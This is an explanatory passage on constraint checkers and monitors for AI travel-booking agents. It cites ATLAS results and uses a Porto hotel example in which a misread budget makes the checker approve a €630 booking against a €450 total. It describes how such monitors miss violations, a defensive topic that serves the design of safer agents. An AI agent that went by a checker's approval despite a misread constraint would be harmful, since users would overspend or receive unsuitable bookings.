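In ATLAS, adding the Constraint Manager raised the share of plans that met every hard constraint by 14 percentage points, a rough sign that the system otherwise overlooked or misunderstood some conditions. Further searches raised the share by up to 15 points, which suggests that missing information was also a problem.

Choi and colleagues also tested ATLAS with live Google searches and told it after each plan which constraints it had broken. Over two rounds of corrections, the share of plans that met every hard constraint rose from 62.8% to 86.1%. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the mistakes that remained after ATLAS was told about them. It may have been unable to find a suitable option, or may have broken one constraint while fixing another.

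This live test left out room types and house rules because ordinary web searches don't usually show them. A checker on a real booking service would have the same problem when a user needs a non-smoking room.

### When the checker approves a violation

A checker that has all the evidence can still approve a violation if the extractor misunderstands the request. Suppose a couple writes, "Find us a hotel in Porto for three nights. We have €450 for it." The extractor records a limit of €450 per night, and the agent proposes a room at €210 a night. The checker approves the room, although three nights cost €630.

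| Requirement | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As extracted: at most €450 per night | €210 is below €450 | Consistent |
| As intended: at most €450 in total | 3 × €210 = €630 | Violated |

The checker correctly compares the right price with the limit it was given, but that limit was extracted incorrectly. It allows the couple to spend up to €1,350, so they would pay €180 more than they have. Repeating the check would not help, because it would use the same limit.

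The opposite mistake causes a false alarm. If the couple's limit were €150 a night and the extractor recorded it as a total, the checker would reject a suitable room at €120 a night because three nights cost €360.

Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 398 values that a small model extracted from users' messages. But the values were details such as phone numbers and account identifiers, which are much less open to interpretation than a statement like "We have €450 for it".

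A checker is more useful if it doesn't share the agent's misreadings. If an agent breaks the budget in 10% of orders and the checker independently misses 20% of those violations, 2% of orders will have an undetected budget violation. If both use the same list of requirements, an error in that list affects both. The checker should extract the requirements from the original message, preferably with a different model.

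Even if a monitor extracts each booking's total correctly, the whole trip can go over budget. With a budget of €600, a €420 hotel and a €230 train journey are each affordable, but together they cost €650. The interwhen monitor could miss this because it checks one booking at a time and keeps notes on search results but not on earlier purchases. A checker for whole trips needs to keep a running total.

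Before paying, the agent could show the couple in Porto how it interpreted their limit: "Three nights cost €630. Your limit is €450 per night." They could then catch the mistake by noticing that the total is too high or that the limit is wrong.
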